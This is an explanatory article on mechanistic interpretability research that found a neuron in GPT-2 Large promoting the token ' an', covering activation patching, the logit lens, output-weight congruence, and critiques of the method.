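# "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2": the neuron that predicts the token " an"

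## The question, the project and the parts of GPT-2 involved

English uses "an" before a word that begins with a vowel sound and "a" before any other, so the right article depends on the next word. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and predicts each token only from the ones before it. If it gives "an" a higher probability in a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree than in the same sentence about a lemon tree, then something in its computation must already reflect a word it has not yet written.

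In early 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for what makes GPT-2 Large, the second largest of the model's four versions, choose " an" over " a". They found that a single unit, neuron 892 in layer 31, is responsible for much of the model's prediction of " an" on a test sentence about an apple tree. The neuron's output weights closely match the model's stored vector for " an", which suggests how it contributes to the prediction. The "an-neuron", as they called it, is one place where the model raises the score of " an", but Miller and Neo said they still lacked a full answer to how GPT-2 chooses between the two articles.

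### A weekend project

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It began at a mechanistic interpretability hackathon held from 20 to 23 January 2023, part of the Alignment Jam series run by the AI safety lab Apart Research. Participants had 48 hours, worked in groups of two to six, and could start from a list of more than 200 research ideas by the event's speaker, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. They joined online or at one of eleven local sites. They submitted fifteen projects, two of them from the London EA Hub, where Miller and Neo took part.

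Everyone who submitted a project rated the others from one to five stars on relevance to safety, contribution to interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. Nanda then made the final choice, and the top projects shared $2,200 in prizes. The generality criterion asked whether a team had tested "more than just one or two different prompts". The "an" neuron entry won, although its central experiment rests on one sentence and an altered copy of it. In *We Discovered An Neuron*, Neo, posting as clementneo, described the neuron as "largely responsible" for predicting the token. The ungrammatical "An Neuron" in the title is a pun on the word the neuron predicts.

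Miller and Neo then extended the entry into a longer post, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They published it on 11 February 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety research first appears, with a link to a version on Neo's site. LessWrong's *Apart Research* page lists it with 143 points and 23 comments. The post is also on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical work, where the *Alignment Jam* page lists it first among the posts that came out of the hackathons. Apart Research published its account of the winning projects on 13 April.

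### From text to tokens, and from vectors to scores

GPT-2 processes text as tokens rather than letters or whole words. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by merging frequent sequences of bytes into longer units. Unrestricted merging wasted slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character, except for spaces. A token can therefore include the space before a word, and the same word is a different token with and without that space. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space.

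The article " an" with its leading space is therefore a different token from "an" without the space. Miller and Neo studied the first, which is the form the article takes in the middle of a sentence. The second is seldom a word on its own. Because " an" has no space after it, the model could in principle add more letters and produce "antagonist", so predicting " an" is not quite the same as predicting the article.

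OpenAI trained the model on a simple task. As the model card for GPT-2 Large from Hugging Face explains, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the same text shifted by one token, with a mask that keeps later tokens out of view. At every position the model thus outputs a guess about the next token. The guess takes the form of 50,257 scores, one per token in the vocabulary, known as logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Every token goes through the same division, so the gap between two logits alone fixes the ratio between the two probabilities:

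P(" an") / P(" a") = e^(logit of " an" − logit of " a")

When the logit difference is zero, the two articles are equally likely. At 1, " an" is about 2.7 times as likely as " a", and below zero " a" is more likely. Miller and Neo used this difference to measure results in their experiments on the apple sentence. It has the advantage of ignoring all other tokens, such as " up" after " picked", but this also means it can't show on its own whether " an" is the model's top prediction.

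GPT-2 Large has 36 layers between the incoming token and the outgoing scores. The usual picture of what happens in them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of transformers, the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which in GPT-2 Large is a list of 1,280 numbers. It starts as the sum of the token's embedding, which is a stored vector for that token, and a vector that marks the position. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each of these reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so after any layer it equals that starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one component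 contributed.

An attention block moves information from one token's position to another's, while an MLP processes each position separately. In the apple sentence, the model predicts the article at the position of " picked", but the word that suggests a vowel, " apple", comes a few tokens earlier. Only attention can move that information forward. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which could learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would give " an" the same probability after " picked" whatever kind of tree came before, so any sensitivity to the fruit has to come from the layers.

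After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the token's logit, which is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into logits at the output, though a model could use separate matrices. Hugging Face's documentation lists these "tied" embeddings as the default.

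GPT-2 uses the same vector to represent " an" in the input and to compute its logit. This matters for the an-neuron because any component that adds something similar to this vector to the stream will tend to raise the logit of " an". Confirming that it does requires running the model, since later layers may cancel the contribution. GPT-2 also rescales the stream (layer normalization) before every block and once more at the end, so the size of a contribution in the middle of the network does not translate directly into a number of logits.

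### What one neuron computes

An MLP in GPT-2 has one hidden layer, and its units are the neurons. Each has a list of input weights and a list of output weights, both as long as the residual stream. Writing x for the stream after rescaling, a neuron does two things:

activation = GELU(input weights · x + bias)

contribution to the stream = activation × output weights

The dot in the first line is again a dot product, so it measures how closely the current stream matches the pattern in the input weights. The bias is a fixed offset. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip below zero in between. A neuron's activation is therefore either close to zero or positive.

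Training fixes the output weights once and for all, and only the activation varies from one text to the next. So a neuron can push the stream in one direction only, harder or more softly (leaving aside the small negative values that GELU permits). If nothing downstream interferes, and up to the rescaling, its effect on the choice of article comes to

activation × (output weights · (vector of " an" − vector of " a"))

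All the neurons in one MLP layer take the same vector as input, and none of them feeds into another, so an experimenter can change one neuron's activation without changing the others in that layer.

The an-neuron is a very small part of GPT-2 Large. A transformer's MLP is usually four times as wide as the stream, which is also the default in *HookedTransformerConfig*, the settings page of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work. At that ratio, GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons per layer (4 × 1,280) and 184,320 across its 36 layers. Each neuron has 1,280 input weights, 1,280 output weights and a bias, which together make up about three millionths of the 774 million parameters listed on the model card (Radford and colleagues' table has 762 million for the model of the same depth and width). Layers are counted from zero, so layer 31 is the thirty-second of 36, and four more layers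 act on the stream after the an-neuron contributes to it.

### Why a neuron with one readable job was of interest

A neuron that helps to write "an" merits a post because single neurons are generally hard to interpret. Researchers once had reason to hope they might be easier. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected recurrent networks, an older type of model, by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

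There is also a theoretical reason to look at neurons in transformers. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the 700th number in the stream to have a meaning of its own. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues explain that the activation function applies to each neuron separately, which should make meaningful properties more likely to line up with individual neurons. MLPs are also wide, which should reduce the need to represent several properties with one neuron.

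This optimism did not hold up well in practice. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons than about attention. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called this gap in their understanding of MLPs a major weakness of their work, since MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) likewise acknowledged interpretable neurons in transformer language models only "in some limited cases".

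The main obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines these as neurons that fire in response to many unrelated features. If a neuron fired on both legal citations and recipes, an observer could not tell from a high activation which was present, and switching the neuron off to study the citations would also affect how the model handles recipes. If enough neurons are like this, describing what individual neurons do explains little about the model.

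It is less certain why neurons are polysemantic than that they are. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Polysemantic neurons can also appear when the network's feature directions are rotated relative to its neurons but the features don't overlap, and they occur in models with spare capacity. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

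The an-neuron looked like an exception to this, and it was in an unexpected place, almost nine tenths of the way through the network. In February 2023 Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, added a note to their paper that described MLP neurons as typically uninterpretable and mentioned Miller and Neo's among the few exceptions. The neuron's position probably makes it easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the last MLP has a simple linear effect on the logits, which one can work out from the weights, and that each further layer in between makes the calculation harder. Only four layers come after the an-neuron's, so a researcher can make a fair guess at what it does by comparing its output weights with the vectors of the tokens. This doesn't work on the input side, because 31 earlier layers have already shaped the vector that makes the neuron fire.

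## Locating the neuron by swapping activations

### A prompt that calls for " an"

Miller and Neo first needed a text on which GPT-2 would rank " an" above every other token, and were surprised by how hard it was to find one. They eventually switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, although it too predicts " an" less often than the word occurs. They guessed that smaller models rely on " a" being the more common article.

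The final prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. All other tokens shared the remaining 36%, so the logit of " an" must have been at least about 0.6 above that of " a" (the natural logarithm of 64/36).

The pear sentence makes an article likely. Without it, the model favoured other continuations, such as " up". The sentence probably also makes the test a little harder, because a model that just repeated its wording, "picked a", would continue with " a".

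Miller and Neo then replaced "apple" with "lemon", and the model predicted " a". They called the apple prompt clean and the lemon prompt corrupted. Because the prompts differ by one word, an indefinite article follows both, and only the choice of article changes.

Miller and Neo modelled this design on *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". The study measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John", and compared the results with those for sentences with other names. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and clementneo described the hackathon prompt as "IOI-inspired". Miller and Neo used one pair of prompts,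 whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged its results over sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

Comparing two prompts can only find components that respond to the difference between them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that comparing a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads can locate components that deal with the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Likewise, comparing the apple and lemon prompts can't reveal how GPT-2 predicts an article after " picked".

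### Reading the prediction between layers

Miller and Neo began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. They did this throughout the network for the apple prompt and plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a".

The difference moved in favour of " a" over roughly the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31. A LessWrong commenter estimated from the graph that the jump was about 1.5 logits, which would multiply the probability of " an" relative to " a" by about 4.5. Miller and Neo suggested that much of the computation in the earlier layers establishes that an indefinite article comes next, and that " a" is the better guess until the model takes the fruit into account.

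The logit lens pointed to layer 31, but it could not show that the final prediction depends on that layer, because it only reads the residual stream and four more layers follow. Testing this requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Swapping whole layers

Activation patching makes such a change. Miller and Neo ran the apple prompt and saved the activations of each layer. They then ran the lemon prompt, but overwrote one layer's activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the model compute as usual. They repeated this for the other layers and recorded each time how far the model shifted towards " an". Their measure was

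recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference, " an" minus " a". A recovery of 100% means that the patch brought back the whole difference seen on the apple prompt, and 0% means that it had no effect. A negative value means that it pushed the model further towards " a".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt, and that a patch raises the lemon prompt's difference to −1. The recovery is (−1 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 50%, yet " a" is still about 2.7 times as likely as " an". A 50% recovery always puts the logit difference midway between those of the two original runs, so it makes " an" more likely than " a" only if " an" led by more on the apple prompt than " a" did on the lemon prompt.

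Miller and Neo credited the technique to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a study of factual recall by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). Meng's team wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 XL, the largest version, let it complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, rather than using a second prompt, and then restored the original state at one token and one layer at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The most effective restoration, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss.

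Heimersheim and Nanda prefer using a second prompt to adding noise, partly because the effect of noise depends heavily on how much the experimenter adds. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, with the same recovery formula applied to probabilities instead of logits.

In Miller and Neo's experiment, the MLPs of layers 0 and 31 stood out. Restoring the MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference. The results also suggested that much of the information about " apple" reaches the position of " picked" through the attention block of layer 26. The attention block of layer 0 mattered too, but Miller and Neo could not explain why. They largely set attention aside after that.

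The result for MLP 0 probably has little to do with articles. Nanda noted that ablating this MLP (removing its contribution) in GPT-2 Small often ruins the model's performance, and conjectured that it acts as an extension of the embedding. On this view, later layers mostly identify a token from the output of MLP 0 rather than from the token's original vector, so restoring that output in the lemon run would amount to changing "lemon" back into "apple". Nanda guessed that the cause was GPT-2's tied embeddings. Representing tokens and scoring them are different tasks, and the first MLP may compensate for using one matrix for both. Nanda called the evidence for this only suggestive. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP was the only one in GPT-2 Small whose removal on its own badly hurt performance on their task, which fits the conjecture but does not explain the effect.

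The 49% for layer 31 looks low because the logit lens had made this layer seem responsible for nearly all of the effect. The commenter who had estimated the jump at 1.5 logits read the neuron's contribution off the patching graph as about 0.4, and asked where the other 1.1 came from. Part of the explanation was that the patching graphs show shares of a gap, not logits. Miller and Neo then asked why the layer recovered only half of the gap. They were not sure, but suggested that on the lemon prompt a later MLP, perhaps that of layer 33, raises the logit of " a", and that restoring layer 31 does little to prevent this.

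This is plausible, and the two methods can disagree anyway. The logit lens compares the stream before and after a layer within a single run, while patching compares the layer's output across two runs. If an MLP raised " an" by the same amount on both prompts, the lens would show a jump, but swapping the MLP's output would change nothing.

### Swapping single neurons

Because the neurons in one MLP do not feed into one another, Miller and Neo could repeat the experiment on individual neurons. They ran the lemon prompt again, each time restoring the apple activation of one neuron in layer 31 and leaving the others at their lemon values. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, slightly more than restoring the whole MLP.

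Miller and Neo concluded in reply to the commenter that the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful". This is true of its net effect, but some neurons could push towards " an" while others push back by about as much. Wang and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) that consistently worked against the correct name. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such negative components can make an incomplete explanation look complete, because restoring only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may still recover the full effect. Some neurons in layer 31 may also fire equally strongly on both prompts, in which case swapping their activations would do nothing, however much they contribute to the prediction.

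The logit difference can also rise either because the score for " an" goes up or because the score for " a" goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this ambiguity a particular risk when restoring activations, because the corrupted run starts with a high probability on the wrong answer, which a patch could reduce merely by disrupting the model. They recommend checking the two logits separately. Miller and Neo acknowledge that suppressing " a" would have had the same effect on their measure. The close match between the neuron's output weights and the vector for " an" makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule out an additional effect through later layers.

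Nanda had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before, and was surprised that it worked. Three years earlier, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues had swapped single neurons of GPT-2 between paired prompts to study gender bias, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure one neuron's part in this shift, Vig and colleagues kept the nurse prompt but set the neuron to the value it had on the man prompt. They did this in several sizes of GPT-2, including Large, with 2,873 combinations of sentence template and profession. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons reproduced the effect of changing all of them.

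Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to subject-verb agreement. They changed a subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the choice between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and found that GPT-2 relies on similar sets of neurons for similar structures. Choosing a verb form is similar to choosing an article, except that the verb must agree with a subject that has already appeared.

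These studies used "neuron" to mean something other than the hidden units inside an MLP, which Miller and Neo swapped. Vig and colleagues swapped individual entries of a layer's representation of a word, and Finlayson and colleagues likewise counted as many neurons per layer as there are numbers in that representation.

Testing neurons one by one is slow because each needs its own run of the model. Testing every MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large would take about 184,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers now often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gradient-based method for tracing how a model computes an answer. They could describe the computation as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the units of sparse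 autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. This suggests that single MLP neurons were a more reasonable place to look than their reputation implied.

### Restoring a neuron and removing it

Recovering half of the gap by restoring a neuron's activation is evidence that the activation is enough to shift the prediction that far, but not that the model needs the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda separate these questions by the direction of the swap. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary.

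Restoring a component and removing it can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce " an", restoring one will work, but removing one won't hurt the prediction because the other remains. If both are necessary, removing either will hurt the prediction, but restoring only one will have no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a small model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron's saved activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head's output is not enough, even though the model needs both components.

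The an-neuron's activation in the apple run results from the computation of 31 earlier layers, including whatever the attention block of layer 26 contributed. The patch therefore shows that information about which article "apple" requires passes through neuron 892, but not that the neuron computes it.

To test whether the neuron is necessary, one could ablate it on the apple prompt, or give it its activation from the lemon run, and check whether " an" is still the top prediction. The published post reports neither test. The hackathon entry seems to have included a test described as ablation, but Nanda objected that it negated the activation, which is a stranger intervention than setting it to zero. Nanda recommended replacing the activation with its average or with a value from another text. Wang and colleagues argue for using the average instead of zero, because zero is arbitrary and later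 parts of the model may rely on a component's usual output.

Even a proper ablation might understate the neuron's role. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that usually copy the name, backup heads took over. MLP neurons can be redundant too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons in another model that help it choose a word beginning with a vowel after " an". On 8,000 prompts ending in that article, ablating all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57. Removing any one of them did almost no damage. These neurons act after the article is in place, so they don't bear directly on how a model chooses it, but they show that testing one neuron at a time can miss an important group.

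### One pair of sentences

All of Miller and Neo's patching results come from the apple prompt and its lemon counterpart. The numbers are exact for this pair, but they don't show whether the neuron does the same for "an hour", "an old man" or even another fruit. "Apple" and "lemon" also differ in more than their first sound, and a single pair can't separate the effect of the sound from the effects of the other differences. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several corrupted prompts for this reason.

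Another commenter asked how Miller and Neo had chosen the task. The choice between "a" and "an" seemed convenient to study, and the commenter suspected it could be the product of p-hacking, in which researchers try many similar tasks and report the one that works. Miller and Neo first explained why the prompt suited the method. When pressed, they said they had no particular reason for picking "a" and "an". It was the first thing they had investigated, and they kept going because they were excited to find a mechanism in a single neuron.

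If that is right, they did not select the task for its result. They searched for a prompt that gave " an" a high probability, not for one that revealed a neuron with a large effect. Chance is also less of a concern than in an experiment with noisy measurements, because the same patch on the same model and prompts gives the same result every time. The search matters more for whether the result holds for other prompts, because the neuron may be unusually active on a prompt where GPT-2 Large is unusually confident of " an". Miller and Neo accepted that patching could establish the neuron's significance only for this prompt, and gave that as their reason for also examining its activity on a large sample of text and its output weights.

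## Testing the neuron on other text and finding more from their weights

### Activations on ordinary text

To see whether neuron 892 mattered beyond the apple sentence, Miller and Neo first looked it up in Neuroscope, Nanda's website, which shows the 20 text samples that most activate each GPT-2 neuron. In this neuron's samples, the activation peaked on tokens just before " an".

Twenty samples show only how a neuron behaves when it activates most strongly, and a description based on them may fit moderate activations less well. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, saw signs of this in a Llama model from Meta. They compared descriptions based on a neuron's weights with descriptions based on the texts that activate it most. The weight-based descriptions had their largest advantage on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where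 they won 63% to 69% of comparisons.

Miller and Neo therefore ran GPT-2 Large on Nanda's *pile-10k*, the first 10,000 elements of The Pile, a large collection of text that includes books, code and academic writing. This gave them about 10 million tokens, in stretches of 1,024. At each position they recorded the neuron's activation and whether " an" had the highest logit of all tokens. They sorted the positions by activation into bins 0.2 wide, and for each bin they calculated

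share = positions where " an" is the top prediction / all positions in the bin

Here " an" has to beat every other token, not only " a".

The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, until it always was. In the comments under the post, Miller and Neo put the threshold at an activation of about 10, above which " an" almost always came first. They suggested that the rise was somewhat noisy because other parts of the model also contribute to predicting " an", or because other logits go up along with it. Small bins may have added to the noise, since the model ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times in the whole dataset, so the 50 bins between 0 and 10 can hold at most 30 such predictions each on average.

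The graph shows how likely " an" is at a given activation, not how active the neuron is when the model predicts " an". Even if " an" is the top prediction at every position with an activation above 10, the model could make most of its 1,500 predictions of " an" while the neuron is barely active.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the neuron causes the prediction, since earlier layers may already have made " an" likely by the time it fires. Some evidence suggests they do. When a commenter asked what feeds into such neurons, Miller and Neo replied that they had briefly compared the residual stream with the an-neuron's input weights throughout the model. The match began to grow only around layer 16, and no single layer seemed responsible. The input weights also match the vector for " an", though less closely than the output weights do. The neuron therefore seems to fire partly because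 the stream already points towards " an", and then to strengthen that direction. Miller and Neo called it at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. The boost can still matter, since restoring it closed half of the gap on the lemon prompt.

### Why " an" so rarely comes first

The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the dataset, eight times as often as GPT-2 Large ranked it as the most likely next token. Miller and Neo took this as a sign that the model systematically under-predicts " an". The two counts alone can't establish that, because a model could give " an" exactly the right probability everywhere and still seldom rank it first.

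Suppose that in 100 places the context shows that " a" or " an" comes next but gives no hint of the word after it, and that " an" is correct in 20 of them. A well-calibrated model gives " an" a probability of 20% and " a" 80% every time, so its top prediction is always " a". It ranks " an" first only where the context strongly suggests a word that begins with a vowel sound, as in the apple tree example.

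To test for under-prediction, one would add up the probabilities that the model gives " an" at all 10 million positions and compare the total with 12,000. The post does not report this total. The low count does explain why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

### Reading the output weights

Miller and Neo next asked how the neuron influences the prediction. They calculated the dot product of its output weights with each token's vector, which they called the neuron's congruence with that token. Multiplied by the neuron's activation, congruence gives its direct push on the token's logit:

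direct push = activation × congruence

If a neuron's congruence with a token were 0.5, an invented value, an activation of 4 would add 2 to the token's logit. This would multiply the token's probability relative to any token with an unchanged logit by about 7.4. The actual effect also depends on the final layer normalization, so the same contribution has a smaller effect when the residual stream is large.

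Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had already derived the same product in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They called the dot product a token's "static score" because it does not depend on the input, and they called the activation the "dynamic coefficient". They left layer normalization out of the derivation and checked separately that their findings held with it included.

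For neuron 892, " an" had the highest congruence of any token, far above arbitrary choices such as " any" and " had". The three other clear outliers were "An", " An" and, well below those two, "an". One commenter found this curious because these tokens can mean quite different things (" An" may be the start of "Ancients", for example). Another suggested that their vectors are similar. If so, output weights that closely match one would tend to match the others too.

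Miller and Neo also calculated the congruence of every neuron in the model with " an". Neuron 892 had by far the highest congruence, but a few others had fairly high values. Miller and Neo thought the model might use these other neurons to predict " an" on prompts where neuron 892 contributes little.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

A commenter asked why Miller and Neo had not used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions. They replied that length matters, because if two neurons' output weights both point exactly along the vector for " an" but one neuron's weights are 100 times as long, that neuron will have 100 times the effect on the logit.

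This is true if the two neurons are equally active, but the commenter was concerned that the length of the output weights might be arbitrary. Suppose a network uses ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its output weights cancels this out exactly, so the network behaves as before. But the neuron's congruence with every token has halved, while its cosine similarities are the same. Miller and Neo accepted that they might need to take the input weights into account, and suggested multiplying congruence by the average squared input weight.

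The commenter pointed out that GPT-2 uses GELU, which doesn't allow this exchange. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84 and 2 into about 1.95, so doubling the input more than doubles the output, and halving the output weights no longer restores the original function. But GELU is almost identical to ReLU for large positive inputs, so the exchange nearly works when a neuron fires strongly, which is the case of interest here. The commenter added that training penalises large weights, which should push input and output weights towards equal length and make the scale less arbitrary, although layer normalization's own adjustable weights complicate this.

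Neither measure accounts for how active a neuron becomes. As another commenter noted, a neuron with lower congruence can contribute more to its token if its activation is higher. Multiplying activation by congruence avoids the problem, because the doubling and halving in the ReLU example cancel out. But finding the activation requires running the model on text, whereas congruence can be calculated from the weights alone, which makes congruence practical for searching all the neurons at once.

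### Two searches for similar neurons

Miller and Neo hoped to use congruence to find a neuron whose activation corresponded perfectly to the model predicting one token. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest congruence and measured the difference between its congruence and the second-highest neuron's. Where the difference was large, they expected the model to rely on that neuron whenever it predicted the token, which should produce a cleaner graph than the an-neuron's.

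This search led to neuron 1921 in layer 28 and the token " though". On pile-10k, its graph was much messier. Neuroscope's examples showed that the neuron predicts both " though" and " however", and both tokens had unusually high congruence with it. In a graph about " though", every position where the neuron fired and " however" was the top prediction counted against the neuron.

This kind of neuron is closer to what Geva and colleagues found to be typical. They asked graduate students to look for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 120 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. The students could assign 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron's list included "which", "whose", "whom" and "who", and another's included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Geva and colleagues concluded that the output weights represent general concepts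 rather than specific tokens.

The an-neuron also matches several tokens, and Miller and Neo were not sure why its graph was cleaner. They suggested that "An" and " An" are too rare to make much difference, and that the neuron's congruence with "an" is too low.

For the second search they required a match in both directions: the neuron had to be the best one for the token, and the token the best one for the neuron. They then scored each pair by multiplying two leads:

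score = (lead over the next-best neuron for the token) × (lead over the next-best token for the neuron)

In an invented example, a neuron and token have a congruence of 5. If the next-best neuron for that token has a congruence of 2, and the neuron's next-best token has 3, the score is (5 − 2) × (5 − 3) = 6. If the neuron's next-best token has 4.8 instead, as might happen with " though" and " however", the score falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The commenter's objection about length also applies here, because lengthening a neuron's output weights increases both differences.

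Neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i", with no leading space, had the highest score. Neuroscope had no data for this neuron, so Miller and Neo took its top examples from pile-10k, which confirmed the connection. They then plotted the share of top predictions against activation for the five highest-scoring pairs and found a strong correlation for each. One of these pairs was neuron 4549 in layer 34 and the token "an" with no leading space, so "an" has a different best-matching neuron with and without the space.

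Avrahamy and colleagues later used kurtosis instead to measure how selective a neuron's output weights are. It is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. In two 7-billion-parameter models, they compared neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in one model and 95% in the other. This supports the idea of looking for a few outliers. Kurtosis would not penalise the " though" neuron for having two outliers, which is reasonable when looking for concept neurons but a drawback when looking for single-token neurons.

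### How well the weights predict behaviour

Five pairs are few in a model with some 184,000 neurons, and these were the pairs most likely to show a correlation. Miller and Neo plotted no pairs with medium or low scores, so their results don't show whether the score separates neurons that predict a token from neurons that don't. They wrote that they did not know whether congruence measures the extent to which a neuron predicts a token. Several less congruent neurons, or attention heads, might predict the token instead. A neuron might also raise the logits of other tokens, leaving the token's probability unchanged, or later layers might cancel its contribution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), a follow-up that reused congruence to select neurons, reported that when high-scoring neurons are highly active, their token is typically the top prediction.

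Some high congruence scores have little to do with what a neuron does. When Miller and Neo listed the best neuron for each token, they found a group of odd tokens with very high congruence. These tokens ranked near the top for many neurons, though at first they all seemed to belong to neuron 3354 in the last layer. Miller and Neo tentatively attributed this to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. McCormick (2025) had a similar problem when comparing neurons with the vocabulary. The closest tokens were often very frequent or very rare, so McCormick filtered those out.

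Avrahamy and colleagues also excluded what they call glitch tokens, whose vectors hardly developed during training and have extreme lengths. Length alone could explain some of the odd matches, because a token with a very long vector will have a large dot product with many neurons. Cosine similarity, the commenter's choice, would remove this effect, which is a reason to use it for comparing tokens.

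Changing neurons' activations gives better evidence that their output weights reveal what they do. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. They had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

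Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, applied a similar approach to Llama 3.1 8B. Davies converted the weights of all 458,752 neurons into token probabilities, which took less than eight seconds, and looked for neurons that favoured "dog" or "California". Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out for "dog", and also matched "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. Davies then clamped the neuron's activation, holding it at a chosen value whatever the input. After "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values reduced the probability of "dog" to zero and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. With the neuron clamped at 145, the version of the model trained to answer questions always chose dogs when asked about its favourite animal. Davies described 145 as arbitrarily high, so this result doesn't show how much the neuron normally contributes.

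The method worked less well for rarer subjects. A search for "Dumbledore" led to a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model generate text about wizards but not about Dumbledore.

The "California" neuron had the opposite effect to the one its weights suggested. When Davies clamped it to a strongly negative value, the probability of "California" after "I live in" rose to nearly 1. This is probably because Davies had looked at input weights, whereas Miller and Neo looked at output weights. Input weights show which pattern a neuron responds to, but not whether the neuron makes the model more or less likely to predict that pattern.

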